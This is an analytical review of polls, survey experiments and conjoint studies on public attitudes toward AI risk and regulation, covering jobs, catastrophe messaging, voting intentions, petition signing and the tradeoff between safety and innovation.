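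Jobs ranked first on average among the survey's themes, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among 18-to-24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth. The themes didn't include electricity bills, so the survey can't be used to compare existential risk with the complaint behind much of the opposition to data centers.

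The ranking is useful to a campaign that has room for one message to the general public, but it doesn't show that any of the messages would lead to action. Picking the best of four messages only ranks them against each other, so all four might persuade many people to sign something, or none might persuade anyone. Including a control group that saw no message would have helped, as would giving participants a petition to sign.

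In focus groups held by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants cared deeply about employment but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Jobs, the most popular theme, may therefore be a poor one for getting people to act, which the advice depends on. Children may be the safer theme, since all three messages about them did well.

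Results also differed among messages about catastrophe. Some of these were about weapons of mass destruction, which can cause mass death. They did modestly well, ahead of messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Their lead over existential risk is consistent with the Quinnipiac poll, in which 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. People may resist stories about machines acting alone more than stories about mass death. But each theme had only three messages, so wording could matter a lot. For example, one message about an AI therapist lowered the overall result for the mental health theme.

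Averages may also be the wrong measure for a campaign. If 5% of people cared enough about extinction to phone a legislator and everyone else found the subject absurd, existential risk would finish last in this survey but still produce many phone calls. Trippenbach and colleagues broke their results down by age, sex and past vote, but not by whether respondents already feared a catastrophe.

In a separate part of their work, Trippenbach and colleagues use surveys in five countries to identify groups that worry about AI and take part in civic life. They selected these groups partly for being more concerned about AI or more exposed to it at work, and partly for being more ready to act, so this overlap can't show that one leads to the other. They also point to internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until August 2025, when stories about suicides linked to chatbots were in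 the news. Searches are evidence of what people do, but the data don't show who searched or why, and they accept that search patterns are volatile.

### Warnings about jobs

Experiments that assign warnings at random can show whether a worry changes what people support. Experiments with warnings about jobs have had mixed results. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Heinrich and Witko, 2025) reports an experiment in which people read news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work, while a comparison group read unrelated material. The researchers expected the news to increase support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of job it described. The average effect was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, perhaps because they could more easily see how it would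 affect them.

Opinions on policy can also change without any rise in fear. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom use generative AI. Those who used it didn't feel more at risk, and they became more positive about the technology but also more supportive of progressive social policy.

The largest of these experiments also looked at political action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They registered their plan in advance, which limits the freedom to pick favorable results afterwards. Some participants read nothing about AI. The others read a statement by a fictional politician that was either optimistic (about productivity and new jobs), pessimistic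 (about job losses and worse conditions) or balanced. None of the statements was about extinction or loss of control.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions, which matched the statements. Compared with people who read nothing, the changes in percentage points were:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
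|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic statement clearly raised demand for government action but barely changed willingness to sign a petition. It had no special effect on support for particular remedies, since all three statements slightly raised support for regulating technology companies, redistribution and education. When Battiston and colleagues followed up with 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views. However, an American election and the fall of the German government had happened in the meantime, and a single short text is a weak test of what a long campaign could do.

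Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why AI hasn't become a polarizing issue. The statements mostly moved people who had leaned the other way. Of the people who chose a petition, those who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were more likely to pick the balanced petition. A party with an extreme position on AI would therefore have little to gain. They claim in their subtitle that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but that is too broad, since the pessimistic statement didn't reduce it. Among people over 65, it raised willingness to sign by about seven points, though this is one of many subgroup results and could be chance. The survey also predates the fight over data centers in the 2026 campaign.

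Blue Rose Research combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Its example warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed new job, free healthcare and protection from losing one's home. Viewers may have liked the promises more than they feared the technology. Blue Rose doesn't report a comparison with videos about catastrophe.

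In the same survey research, 58% preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits, while 20% preferred giving those companies incentives to innovate. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calls this a false choice in its critique *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). The question also puts the cost on the companies, so it can't show what respondents would give up themselves.

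### Signing a petition or only saying so

At the end of Battiston and colleagues' survey, participants could follow a link to Change.org and sign the petition they had chosen. About 43% had said they would sign, but only about 3% did. Some of the gap is hypothetical bias, the tendency to overstate what one would do. Some is probably inconvenience, because participants had to leave the survey and sign in public on another website. The researchers wanted to put the link right after the question, but the polling company didn't allow it.

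Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so even here the effect of the warning on actual signing is unknown. All three petitions were about the economic effects of AI. The balanced one received 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real petition signatures as an outcome and found that conversations with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. The petitions covered subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. Participants could also click a button up to 100 times to raise more money for an organization, which measured their willingness to make an effort. The disarmament petition suggests that people will sometimes act on a catastrophic risk, but the experiments tested whether AI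 can persuade people, not whether fear of AI leads them to act.

The evidence about AI extinction itself covers only attitudes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Afterward, they thought extinction was more likely and wanted to give it higher priority. However, people who attend such a talk are unusually interested in the subject, and there was no comparison group. The reported outcomes also don't include actions such as donating, signing a petition or writing to a legislator.

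No published study appears to both separate worry about AI catastrophe from other worries about AI and measure a real political act. Researchers could ask people separately about extinction, jobs, children and bills, then invite them some weeks later to sign a petition for AI safety rules. Better still, they could randomly assign people to receive warnings about different dangers. If only 3% of people sign without a warning, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 4%.

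## Asking voters whether a candidate's AI position would sway them

Pollsters often ask voters whether a candidate's position on AI would change their vote. Respondents usually favor the candidate who wants stricter rules, sometimes by three to one. Their answers are a fair guide to which position voters prefer, but a poor guide to how many votes that position would change. None of the main vote questions mentions extinction or loss of control.

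### What pollsters asked

In an early example, the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* asked 1,021 voters to choose between two candidates in their district. One supported regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large", and the other wanted a hands-off policy because the potential economic benefits were so significant. Voters preferred the first candidate by 76% to 24%. These shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say they were unsure. In the same poll, 36% were unsure whether they trusted Joe Biden or Donald Trump more on AI. The poll ran on January 15, evidently in 2024, since it described Biden and Trump as the likely presidential nominees.

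Polls more often ask whether a position would make people more or less likely to support someone. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November poll of 2,257 likely voters for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, asked about a member of Congress who supported a bill "blocking states from passing any laws regulating artificial intelligence". Thirty percent said this would make them more likely to vote for the member, 46% said less likely, and 25% weren't sure.

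Politico polled 2,035 adults in April 2026 about hypothetical matchups between candidates. According to a repost of its story, *Poll* (2026), people were much less likely to choose candidates backed by a group that wanted looser AI rules than those backed by a group that wanted stricter ones. BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms* reports that 41% of respondents thought special interest groups had too much influence over politics. That view should have hurt both kinds of candidate, since both had a group's backing, so the gap probably reflects views about AI.

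The largest survey was *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Toscano and Stone polled almost 6,200 Americans, with extra interviews in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. Each respondent heard about one candidate in their district, whose party and position the researchers picked at random. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits to generate power for data centers. Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone conclude that a politician's stance on AI matters to voters' choices, but advise taking what people say about shifting their vote "with a grain of salt".

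Two other results show support for AI regulation but not whether the issue would affect votes. In early 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. Its *New Polling* reported that 81% in both groups preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation. The House questionnaire, published as *Generic Toplines* (2026), includes no question about whether AI would affect anyone's vote. The closeness of these races doesn't mean that opinions on regulation will decide them, particularly when 85% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans give the same answer.

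The other comes from the Rainey Center, an American policy organization. In *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports that 81% of voters call it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Someone who cares only about jobs can agree, as can someone who wants the plan to include very little regulation. Few people would say that a presidential candidate should have no plan.

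### Sponsors and wording

Several of these sponsors campaign on AI. The AI Policy Institute says its core mission is to show that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. It was founded to press for policies against catastrophic risk, and it has a sister advocacy organization. The Institute for Family Studies publicly warned against preemption, the policy of stopping states from regulating AI, before it polled on the subject.

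Some of the wording favors one side. The 2024 matchup is fairly balanced, since it gives a reason for each candidate's position. But "supports regulating AI" could mean anything from a labeling rule to a ban, while "hands-off" means almost no regulation, so voters who want light rules have to choose the candidate who supports regulation.

The guardrails question in the 2026 battleground polling is more slanted. It describes guardrails as preventing AI from being used to make bioweapons and from evading human control, and it mentions no drawback. Under the alternative, users are responsible for anything illegal and companies have no further obligations. But elsewhere in the same questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute gave arguments on both sides. It told respondents that opponents say a bill requiring safety tests would slow innovation and give the government too much control, and 76% still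 supported the bill, with 10% opposed. So the slant can't explain most of the majority support for guardrails.

Demand Progress gave no argument for the bill in its vote question, and had already asked whether respondents trusted AI companies (70% didn't) and whether those companies had too much influence. That order may have made respondents more inclined to punish a candidate who backed the bill. But a later question gave both parties' arguments about adding the same policy to the annual military funding bill, including the claim that it would increase innovation and growth. Respondents opposed adding it by 48% to 30%, about the same margin as in the vote question.

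Toscano and Stone tried to word the survey neutrally, and several respondents even complained that it favored the AI industry. Their choice of positions is a bigger problem. Making companies liable for harm to children is very hard to oppose, and no candidate in the survey opposed it. A favorable response may show that people want to protect children, whatever they think of AI.

The sponsors' preferences probably affect which questions they ask more than how they phrase them. In their surveys, Demand Progress and the Institute for Family Studies did not ask about a candidate who wanted strict AI rules that would require voters to give something up.

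### Why the answers overstate the effect

When a poll asks whether a candidate's AI position would make respondents more or less likely to vote for the candidate, they know little or nothing else about the candidate, so they can agree without giving anything up. Their answers also don't show how much their chance of voting for the candidate would change. A loyal Democrat whose chance of voting for her senator falls from 99% to 98% can truthfully say she is less likely to vote for him.

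People may also be unable to say what would move them, and report whether they like the policy instead, as Graham and Coppock found. The Demand Progress poll offers a rough check, because it asked for respondents' views of the policy just before asking about their vote:

| | States should be allowed to make AI laws | Less likely to vote for a member who would block them | States should not be allowed to | More likely to vote for that member |
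|---|---|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 52% | 46% | 35% | 30% |
| Democrats | 57% | 47% | 30% | 28% |
| Republicans | 47% | 40% | 41% | 35% |
| Independents | 54% | 49% | 34% | 25% |

The vote answers nearly match the policy answers, but are a few points lower because more people were unsure. If the vote answers measured how much the issue mattered, we would expect many people with a view on state AI laws to say it wouldn't affect their vote, but the question didn't offer that answer. Some of those people may have chosen "not sure", but at most a quarter of respondents did.

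The Republican row is hard to take literally. Four in ten Republicans said they would be less likely to vote for a member who backed the bill, a policy Trump supported. A year later, 6% of Republicans voted for a Democratic House candidate. Not every Republican on the ballot had backed preemption, but the gap suggests that Republicans who say they are "less likely" to vote for a member may still do so when the alternative is a Democrat.

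Party also changes the answers. When Demand Progress told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill, and asked about a Democratic member who supported it, the share less likely to support the member rose from 47% to 61%, and the share more likely to do so fell from 28% to 15%. The second question differed in other ways, so the party label may not account for the whole change. Still, many of these Democrats seem to have reacted to Trump as much as to AI. About half also said they would be more likely to support a challenger in the member's next primary, where they could act on the issue without helping Republicans.

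The Institute for Family Studies survey used random assignment, so its comparison between positions is fair. But it measures how people predict they would vote, not how they do vote. The candidate also has no opponent, so a Republican who dislikes her candidate's position on data centers doesn't have to decide whether she dislikes it enough to help elect a Democrat.

The results for smaller subgroups are also shaky. Toscano and Stone report that Republican candidates who support preemption lose a lot of support in the most Republican states, even among Republican voters, but that Republican voters in the most Democratic states favor such candidates. Dividing the 6,200 respondents by the candidate's party and position, the type of state and their own politics gives 36 groups averaging about 170 people. The groups in Democratic states are smaller because most of the extra interviews were elsewhere.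 In groups of that size, chance could move the gap between "more likely" and "less likely" by ten points or more. The result from the Democratic states is also hard to reconcile with Toscano and Stone's claim that no pro-AI position helps elected officials politically.

### Making AI compete with other issues

A conjoint experiment that varies candidates' party, economic policies and position on AI together is a stronger test, because respondents choose between candidates without having to explain why.

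Alvarez and Morrier (2025), in *Do Polarized Issues Carry More Weight in Voter Decision-Making?*, show how to turn such choices into a weight for each issue. Just after the 2022 midterms, they asked 2,109 registered voters for their views on 19 proposals, such as a $15 minimum wage. Each voter then chose between six pairs of candidates for Congress. The candidates in each pair took random positions on the same two proposals. The weight of an issue is

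P(vote for a candidate | agree with the candidate on the issue) − P(vote for a candidate | disagree on the issue).

Comparing candidates by whether the voter agrees with them is important because vote totals can hide how much voters care. If half of voters want to pause AI, half don't, and everyone votes on that alone, a candidate gets 50% of the vote whether they favor or oppose a pause. The position seems to have no effect even though it decided every vote. If 70% wanted a pause and agreement on it made voters 20 points more likely to support a candidate, supporting a pause instead of opposing it would gain the candidate only 8 points overall (70% of 20, minus 30% of 20).

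Alvarez and Morrier found weights ranging from 14 points for cutting the top income tax rate to 36 for abolishing the Electoral College. If voters who were neutral on a proposal are counted as unaffected by it, the weight for the tax cut falls to about 7 points, but the weight for abolishing the Electoral College hardly changes. Wording also made some difference, with five proposals about climate change having weights between 25 and 29 points.

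These weights are probably much higher than they would be in an election, because participants saw no party labels and only two issues. The candidates' positions were also random, so a voter with views on both issues had to sacrifice one for the other in only about one in eight pairs of candidates.

Alvarez and Morrier also found that issues carried more weight when voters' positions on them followed party lines, but not when voters were merely divided. If this holds for AI, the issue would probably carry little weight for now. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey asked people to compare how Kamala Harris and Trump would have handled eight policy areas, and AI regulation drew the most "about the same" answers, at 24%.

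However, new issues can sway voters before the parties have clearly divided over them. Breckwoldt (2025), in *Who cares about the culture war?*, tested this in Britain with recent disputes, such as those over statues of slave traders, diversity training and transgender athletes. In May 2023, 7,675 people chose between two candidates to lead their preferred party. Each candidate had two economic policies, one on a long-running subject such as immigration, and one on a culture-war subject.

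The culture-war policies affected choices about as much as the other kinds of policy did. Among people who wanted to end mandatory diversity training, candidates who promised to do so were chosen 60% of the time, where 50% would mean the promise made no difference. Among supporters of higher health spending, candidates who promised it were chosen 66% of the time. Among people who opposed letting transgender women compete in women's sport, candidates who would allow it were chosen only 36% of the time.

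Culture-war policies consistently swayed people with conservative views on them, but several had no clear effect on people with progressive views. Disagreement with a policy tended to matter more than agreement. Breckwoldt thinks this is because agreement bias makes stated support look stronger than it is. If the same is true of AI, a candidate who backs a pause that 60% of people endorse might lose more votes from the minority who oppose it than they gain from its supporters.

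Breckwoldt kept party fixed, so respondents could choose on policy without abandoning their side. This makes his experiment closer to an American primary than to a contest between a Republican and a Democrat. He warns that in a general election under Britain's voting system, a disliked policy wouldn't necessarily make people leave their party. Like Alvarez and Morrier, he also gave every policy equal space, whereas a real candidate might mention AI once in a campaign about prices.

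### No candidate experiment on catastrophe

No published experiment appears to have varied a candidate's position on AI catastrophe. The conjoint in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* varies a regulation's purpose, who writes it and whether it is national or international, but has no candidates. Toscano and Stone asked about something close to loss of control, though not as a candidate's position. They found that 69% wanted major fines or penalties for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, about the same share as for a company whose chatbot talked a depressed teenager into suicide. However, 43% wanted such penalties for a company whose AI gave a student incorrect study help, so some respondents were probably ready to punish AI companies for almost anything.

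Campaign message tests also don't show how warnings about extinction affect votes. Trippenbach and colleagues included such messages, but asked which were most compelling, not whom people would vote for. Blue Rose Research measured how videos changed support for Democrats, without asking viewers to explain their own votes, but the AI video it presents is about jobs. ITIF objects that the video's forecast of job losses has no credible empirical basis. The video's effect might shrink if an opponent raised this objection, and survey experiments on a single video rarely include a reply.

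Democrats also tried AI messages on real voters, buying $4 million of ads against Republican incumbents in key House races a few days before the midterms (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). Unless the party chose at random who saw the ads, it would struggle to separate their effect from everything else in those races.

The most direct evidence about catastrophe is anecdotal. In *voters are surprisingly open to talking about ai risk*, a volunteer who canvassed for politicians friendly to AI safety, such as New York congressional candidate Alex Bores, reports that voters had become willing to discuss existential risk within about six months. Other volunteers had similar conversations. But people are often polite to canvassers, and the volunteers were already committed to the cause. Willingness to talk about extinction is also weak evidence that the conversation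 won a vote.

We don't know whether warning of an AI catastrophe would help or hurt a candidate. It could attract the voters who think extinction is likely, or make the candidate seem strange to everyone else. If it did both, the gains and losses could cancel out, and the issue would look unimportant even though it changed how some people voted.

A moderately sized experiment could use 2,000 people, each shown eight pairs of candidates and asked to choose one from each pair. Every candidate would take one of three positions on AI: a pause until developers can show that they can control more powerful systems, safety rules for children, or no new rules. If 27% of respondents thought extinction likely, as in The Argument's poll, researchers could probably detect whether the pause shifted that group's votes about five percentage points more than everyone else's. They should ask about extinction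 in a separate survey some weeks earlier, so that the question doesn't prompt people to vote with extinction in mind.

### What a direct question can show

The simple questions are still useful for finding out which position hurts a candidate. Sponsors with different politics got mostly similar answers, as did Politico, which wasn't campaigning for AI rules. When the AI Policy Institute showed voters quotes from politicians without naming the speakers, remarks by Senator Ted Cruz that dismissed concerns about AI did worst, while Republicans and Democrats who talked about responsible regulation both did well. Leaving out the names makes the test unrealistic as a guide to votes, but it separates people's opinions of the position from their opinions of Cruz.

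The answers can also indicate which side feels more strongly. In the Demand Progress poll, 24% said they would be much less likely to vote for a member who backed preemption, and 10% said much more likely. Even if nearly all of both groups were exaggerating, the member would probably lose more votes than he gained, unless the opponents were exaggerating much more than the supporters.

Such a loss could be very small. If one in twenty of those who said "less likely" really left and one in twenty of those who said "more likely" really joined, the member would lose 2.3% of voters and gain 1.5%. That could decide a close race, but few people would notice it in any other. It would also fit the post-election poll Mills reported, in which 1% of respondents named AI as what drove their vote.

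## Conjoint experiments on how AI should be regulated

When people choose between candidates, party loyalty can hide what they think about AI. Researchers can avoid this by asking people to compare AI regulations instead. In a December 2025 experiment of this kind, people in seven countries generally preferred rules meant to keep them safe to rules meant to encourage innovation, and the preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky. But respondents weren't told what they would have to give up for safety, and the experiment measured general unease about AI rather than concern about catastrophe.

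### Safety or innovation in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three pairs about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A computer set three features of each proposal at random:

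- Purpose: strengthening "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- Authority: government or technology firms would develop the rules
- Level: the rules would be national or international

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal meant to strengthen safety than one meant to strengthen innovation. Authority and level each changed that likelihood by about three points. The table shows the effects in percentage points, with a minus sign where respondents preferred the alternative.

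| | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
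| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The preference for safety measured in China and India could be due to chance, so Lundgren and Tallberg go too far when they write that people in all seven countries prefer safety. Both results become statistically significant without the survey weights, which correct for groups that rarely answer online surveys. The weights matter a lot in India, where few people with little schooling took part and some respondents count 17 times as much as the average one. In China, the sample was large enough that an effect of more than about three points is unlikely. Chinese respondents may have been indifferent, or split evenly between people who wanted safety and people who wanted innovation.

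The overall figure of 12.5 points is an average with each country weighted equally. Weighting the countries by population would reduce it to about five points, because China and India have far more people than the other five combined.

In most of these countries, the purpose of the rules mattered more than the other two features combined. Americans liked proposals less when technology firms wrote the rules, but by the study's estimates they would usually still choose such a proposal if it was for safety. In China, who wrote the rules mattered about eight times as much as their purpose.

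The preference for safety was similar for AI in the workplace (12.1 points), policing (11.8) and warfare (13.7). Warfare comes closest of the three to mass death and loss of control, and respondents read about drones and missile systems that can operate with little or no human oversight. If fear of those outcomes were behind the preference for safety, we might expect it to be more than a point or two stronger for warfare than for the other two.

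A safety purpose raised a proposal's rating by only about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, and even the less popular options averaged above the midpoint. Many people were therefore probably choosing between two proposals they mildly liked, and gave up little by rejecting one.

### What a 12-point gap means

The gap of 12.5 points corresponds to marginal means of about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation. These figures understate how often respondents chose safety when it was paired with innovation, because marginal means also include pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. When both were for safety, respondents had to choose one and reject the other, which moves the average toward 50%.

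If every feature were fully independent, the two proposals would have the same purpose in half of all pairs. Let *p* be how often people chose safety in the other half. Then

½ × 50% + ½ × *p* = 56.25%,

so *p* would be 62.5%. However, the survey software never showed two identical proposals. Three features with two options each give eight possible proposals, so any proposal could appear alongside seven others, three of which had the same purpose. The purposes therefore matched in 3/7 of pairs, or about 43%, and the correct equation is

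3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × *p* = 56.25%.

This gives a *p* of about 61%, the share of the time people chose safety when they had to choose between it and innovation. The same calculation gives 69% in the United Kingdom, 65% in the United States and 51% in China. Even if everyone had always chosen safety, the marginal means would have been only 79% for safety and 21% for innovation.

Ordinary polls tend to find larger majorities. In March 2025, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found that 62% of American voters wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair even if they slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules. Among those who took a side, 76% wanted strict rules, compared with 65% of Americans in the conjoint experiment. In seven EU countries, YouGov found that 55% to 73% put effective regulation ahead of the free development of technology, while 11% to 20% took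 the opposite view (Euronews, 2025).

Part of the difference comes from people who are unsure, who can say so in many polls but have to choose in a conjoint experiment. If the undecided 18% in the Change Research poll had split evenly, 71% would have chosen strict rules, which is closer to 65%. The questions also differ. Change Research asked people to choose between strict rules and fewer rules, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked them to choose between regulations with different purposes, so someone who wanted less regulation had no good option.

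Careless answers could also shrink the measured preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. About 39% failed an attention check, a long question about news sources that ended by telling them to select only radio and TikTok. Because proposals were randomly assigned, careless answers don't favor safety or innovation, but they do push every result toward an even split. The effect was probably small here, since people who passed the check had only slightly stronger preferences than the full sample.

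The 61% also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. It could mean that 61% of people choose safety every time and the rest never do, or that nearly everyone leans slightly toward it. The difference matters for politics, because people who always choose safety might keep doing so when they have to give something up for it. Each respondent saw about five pairs in which the purposes differed, so the researchers could check how consistently each person chose safety.

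### People who see AI as risky

Before the experiment, respondents rated AI from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who answered 5 to 7 with people who answered 1 to 3. The preference for safety was "substantially larger" among those who saw AI as a risk, though the study shows the difference only in a chart, without an exact figure. People who found AI's consequences unpredictable also had a stronger preference for safety, as did people who expected AI to affect them badly.

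This is the closest published test of whether worry about AI predicts which rules people choose. It also avoids agreement bias, because respondents can't say yes to both proposals and the risk question has opposite answers at the two ends of its scale.

Worry was only weakly linked to support for regulation in general. The correlation between seeing AI as a risk and agreeing that it requires regulation was 0.11, far below the 0.64 that Bullock and colleagues found between perceived risk and support for bans. They averaged several statements, which reduced random error in their scores, and agreement bias may also have strengthened their correlation. Combining all seven countries lowers the first correlation, because Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and the most supportive of regulating it.

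Once the researchers accounted for country and for traits such as age and education, people who saw AI as a risk scored about 0.6 points higher on the seven-point scale of support for regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity. The difference between people over 65 and people under 35 was about as large. People who saw AI as neither were the least supportive, so some people apparently want regulation because they expect AI to be important, whether or not they fear it.

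Differences between countries may also explain some of the stronger preference for safety among worried people. The comparison combines all seven countries, and Chinese respondents were the most likely to call AI an opportunity and had the weakest preference for safety. Suppose worry had no effect on choices within China or the United Kingdom. If the unworried group were half Chinese and half British, its preference for safety would be about 12 points, the average of the two countries' results. If the worried group were one-tenth Chinese and the rest British, its preference would be about 20 points. The eight-point gap would come entirely from the different mix of nationalities. Comparing worried and unworried people within each country would avoid this problem.

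It may also affect the study's finding about elites, defined as people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job. Their preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker than that of people with none of these. But 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Elites may therefore have had a weaker preference partly because more of them were from India and China.

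People on the left and right chose similarly, which fits the evidence that AI has not yet become a partisan issue. The roughly 3,300 people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI had about the same preference for safety as everyone else. This is weak evidence that respondents weren't just making up opinions, since people who know little about AI would be more likely to do that. But both groups may simply have reacted to the appealing word "safety".

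The test provides little evidence about concern about catastrophe, because the risk question covers any kind of danger. The introductions to the three subjects mentioned job losses, surveillance, bias, arms races and human responsibility in war, but not extinction. A respondent who chose safety could have had any of these in mind.

### A goal without a price

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* presents innovation as a purpose that a regulation might have. Respondents who chose safety gave up a proposal to encourage innovation, so the test is harder than asking whether they support safety rules. But they did not learn how much slower the economy would grow or how long a new medicine would be delayed, so they could assume that the losses would be small or would fall on technology companies. The introductions mentioned benefits such as productivity and security but gave no amounts. Innovation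 is also an odd purpose for a regulation, since many people think of regulation as a way to prevent harm.

This limits what we can conclude from the study about policy. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the least popular combination, national rules written by companies to encourage innovation, with the current American approach, and argue that American policy is out of line with what the public wants. Their argument fairly describes the goals people prefer, but Americans might accept more of the current approach if they knew what the alternative would cost.

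Other research suggests that the costs of regulation do affect support for it. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and ways to manage it without government. They ran the study in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024, and covered policy areas including privacy, misinformation, security, job losses and discrimination. All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation, but in most areas, arguments about costs reduced it the most.

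Gallego and Kuo found that support for AI regulation fell when people heard about its costs. They conclude that concern about AI also falls, but a person can remain just as worried and decide that a particular rule isn't worth the costs.

### Jobs against moral concerns

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret 2022) reports an older conjoint experiment that did vary economic consequences. In 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, 932 people in five countries read descriptions of two algorithms and chose which one should be prohibited. Each person made five of these choices. The descriptions varied seven features, including whether the algorithm would put people like the respondent out of work, whether it would create jobs, and how it treated people and their data. The table shows, in percentage points, how much four of these features changed the chance that respondents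 would prohibit an algorithm.

| | High risk of job loss | Creates jobs | Shares data without consent | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3 (not significant) | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9 (not significant) | +4 (not significant) |
| India | +7 | −7 (not significant) | +8 | +2 (not significant) |

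The comparison is with an algorithm that lacked the feature. The Indian figure for job loss is for a "somewhat high" risk.

Economic consequences and moral concerns both affected what people wanted to prohibit. In Germany, sharing data without consent mattered more than either economic feature. In China, creating jobs had the largest effect of the four features. Ehret suggests that people in richer countries give more weight to moral concerns, but the samples averaged fewer than 200 people per country, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The Indian sample was also mostly male, urban and educated.

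Ehret also estimated how people would respond to combinations of features. One combination was an algorithm that discriminated, shared data without consent, chose between people and money, and was impossible to understand. People were at least as likely to prohibit it as an average algorithm, even if it created jobs and threatened none. If an algorithm had none of these faults but put many people out of work and created no jobs, Germans were less likely to prohibit it than an average algorithm, and people in the other four countries were about as likely to prohibit either.

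Ehret concludes that moral harms "vastly" outweigh economic benefits, but this comparison sets four moral harms against two economic benefits. Individually, the moral and economic features had effects of similar size in most countries. The results therefore don't show that people would accept a large economic loss to avoid a single moral harm.

The results give a rough idea of how people respond to the downsides of a restriction. Prohibiting an algorithm that creates jobs presumably means losing those jobs, and respondents were 7 to 14 points less likely to prohibit one. But they were told what each algorithm would do, not what people would give up by regulating it. They also had to prohibit one algorithm from every pair, so we can't tell whether they would have prohibited either if they could have allowed both.

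None of the features described a risk of catastrophe. The closest was whether the algorithm made choices between people and things, and it had little effect. We can learn little from this about fear of extinction, because deciding whom or what to protect is very different from escaping human control.

### Putting a price on AI rules

AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) notes that the public's preferences among approaches to AI regulation "have rarely been measured against the tradeoffs each entails." Conjoint experiments can measure these tradeoffs because researchers can include a price as one of the features of each proposal. For example, if a safety test makes people 10 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, and every additional $100 a year in household costs makes them 4 points less likely, the test is worth about $250 a year to the average respondent (10 ÷ 4 × $100).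 Researchers could calculate this separately for people who think extinction is likely and for everyone else. If both groups would pay the same amount, the belief would seem to have little effect on the costs people accept.

The closest example that includes prices comes from consumer research. In *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2021) asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between personal AI assistants. Participants would pay more for an assistant whose workings they could understand, but not for one that was better for the environment.

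An explainable assistant benefits the person who buys it, while a greener one benefits everyone a little. Preventing an AI catastrophe would also benefit everyone, including people who paid nothing, which might make people reluctant to pay for it themselves. But a consumer who buys a greener assistant can't make anyone else buy one, and a regulation can make everyone contribute. People who wouldn't pay alone might still support such a regulation, so the German result is a poor guide to how they would vote on it.

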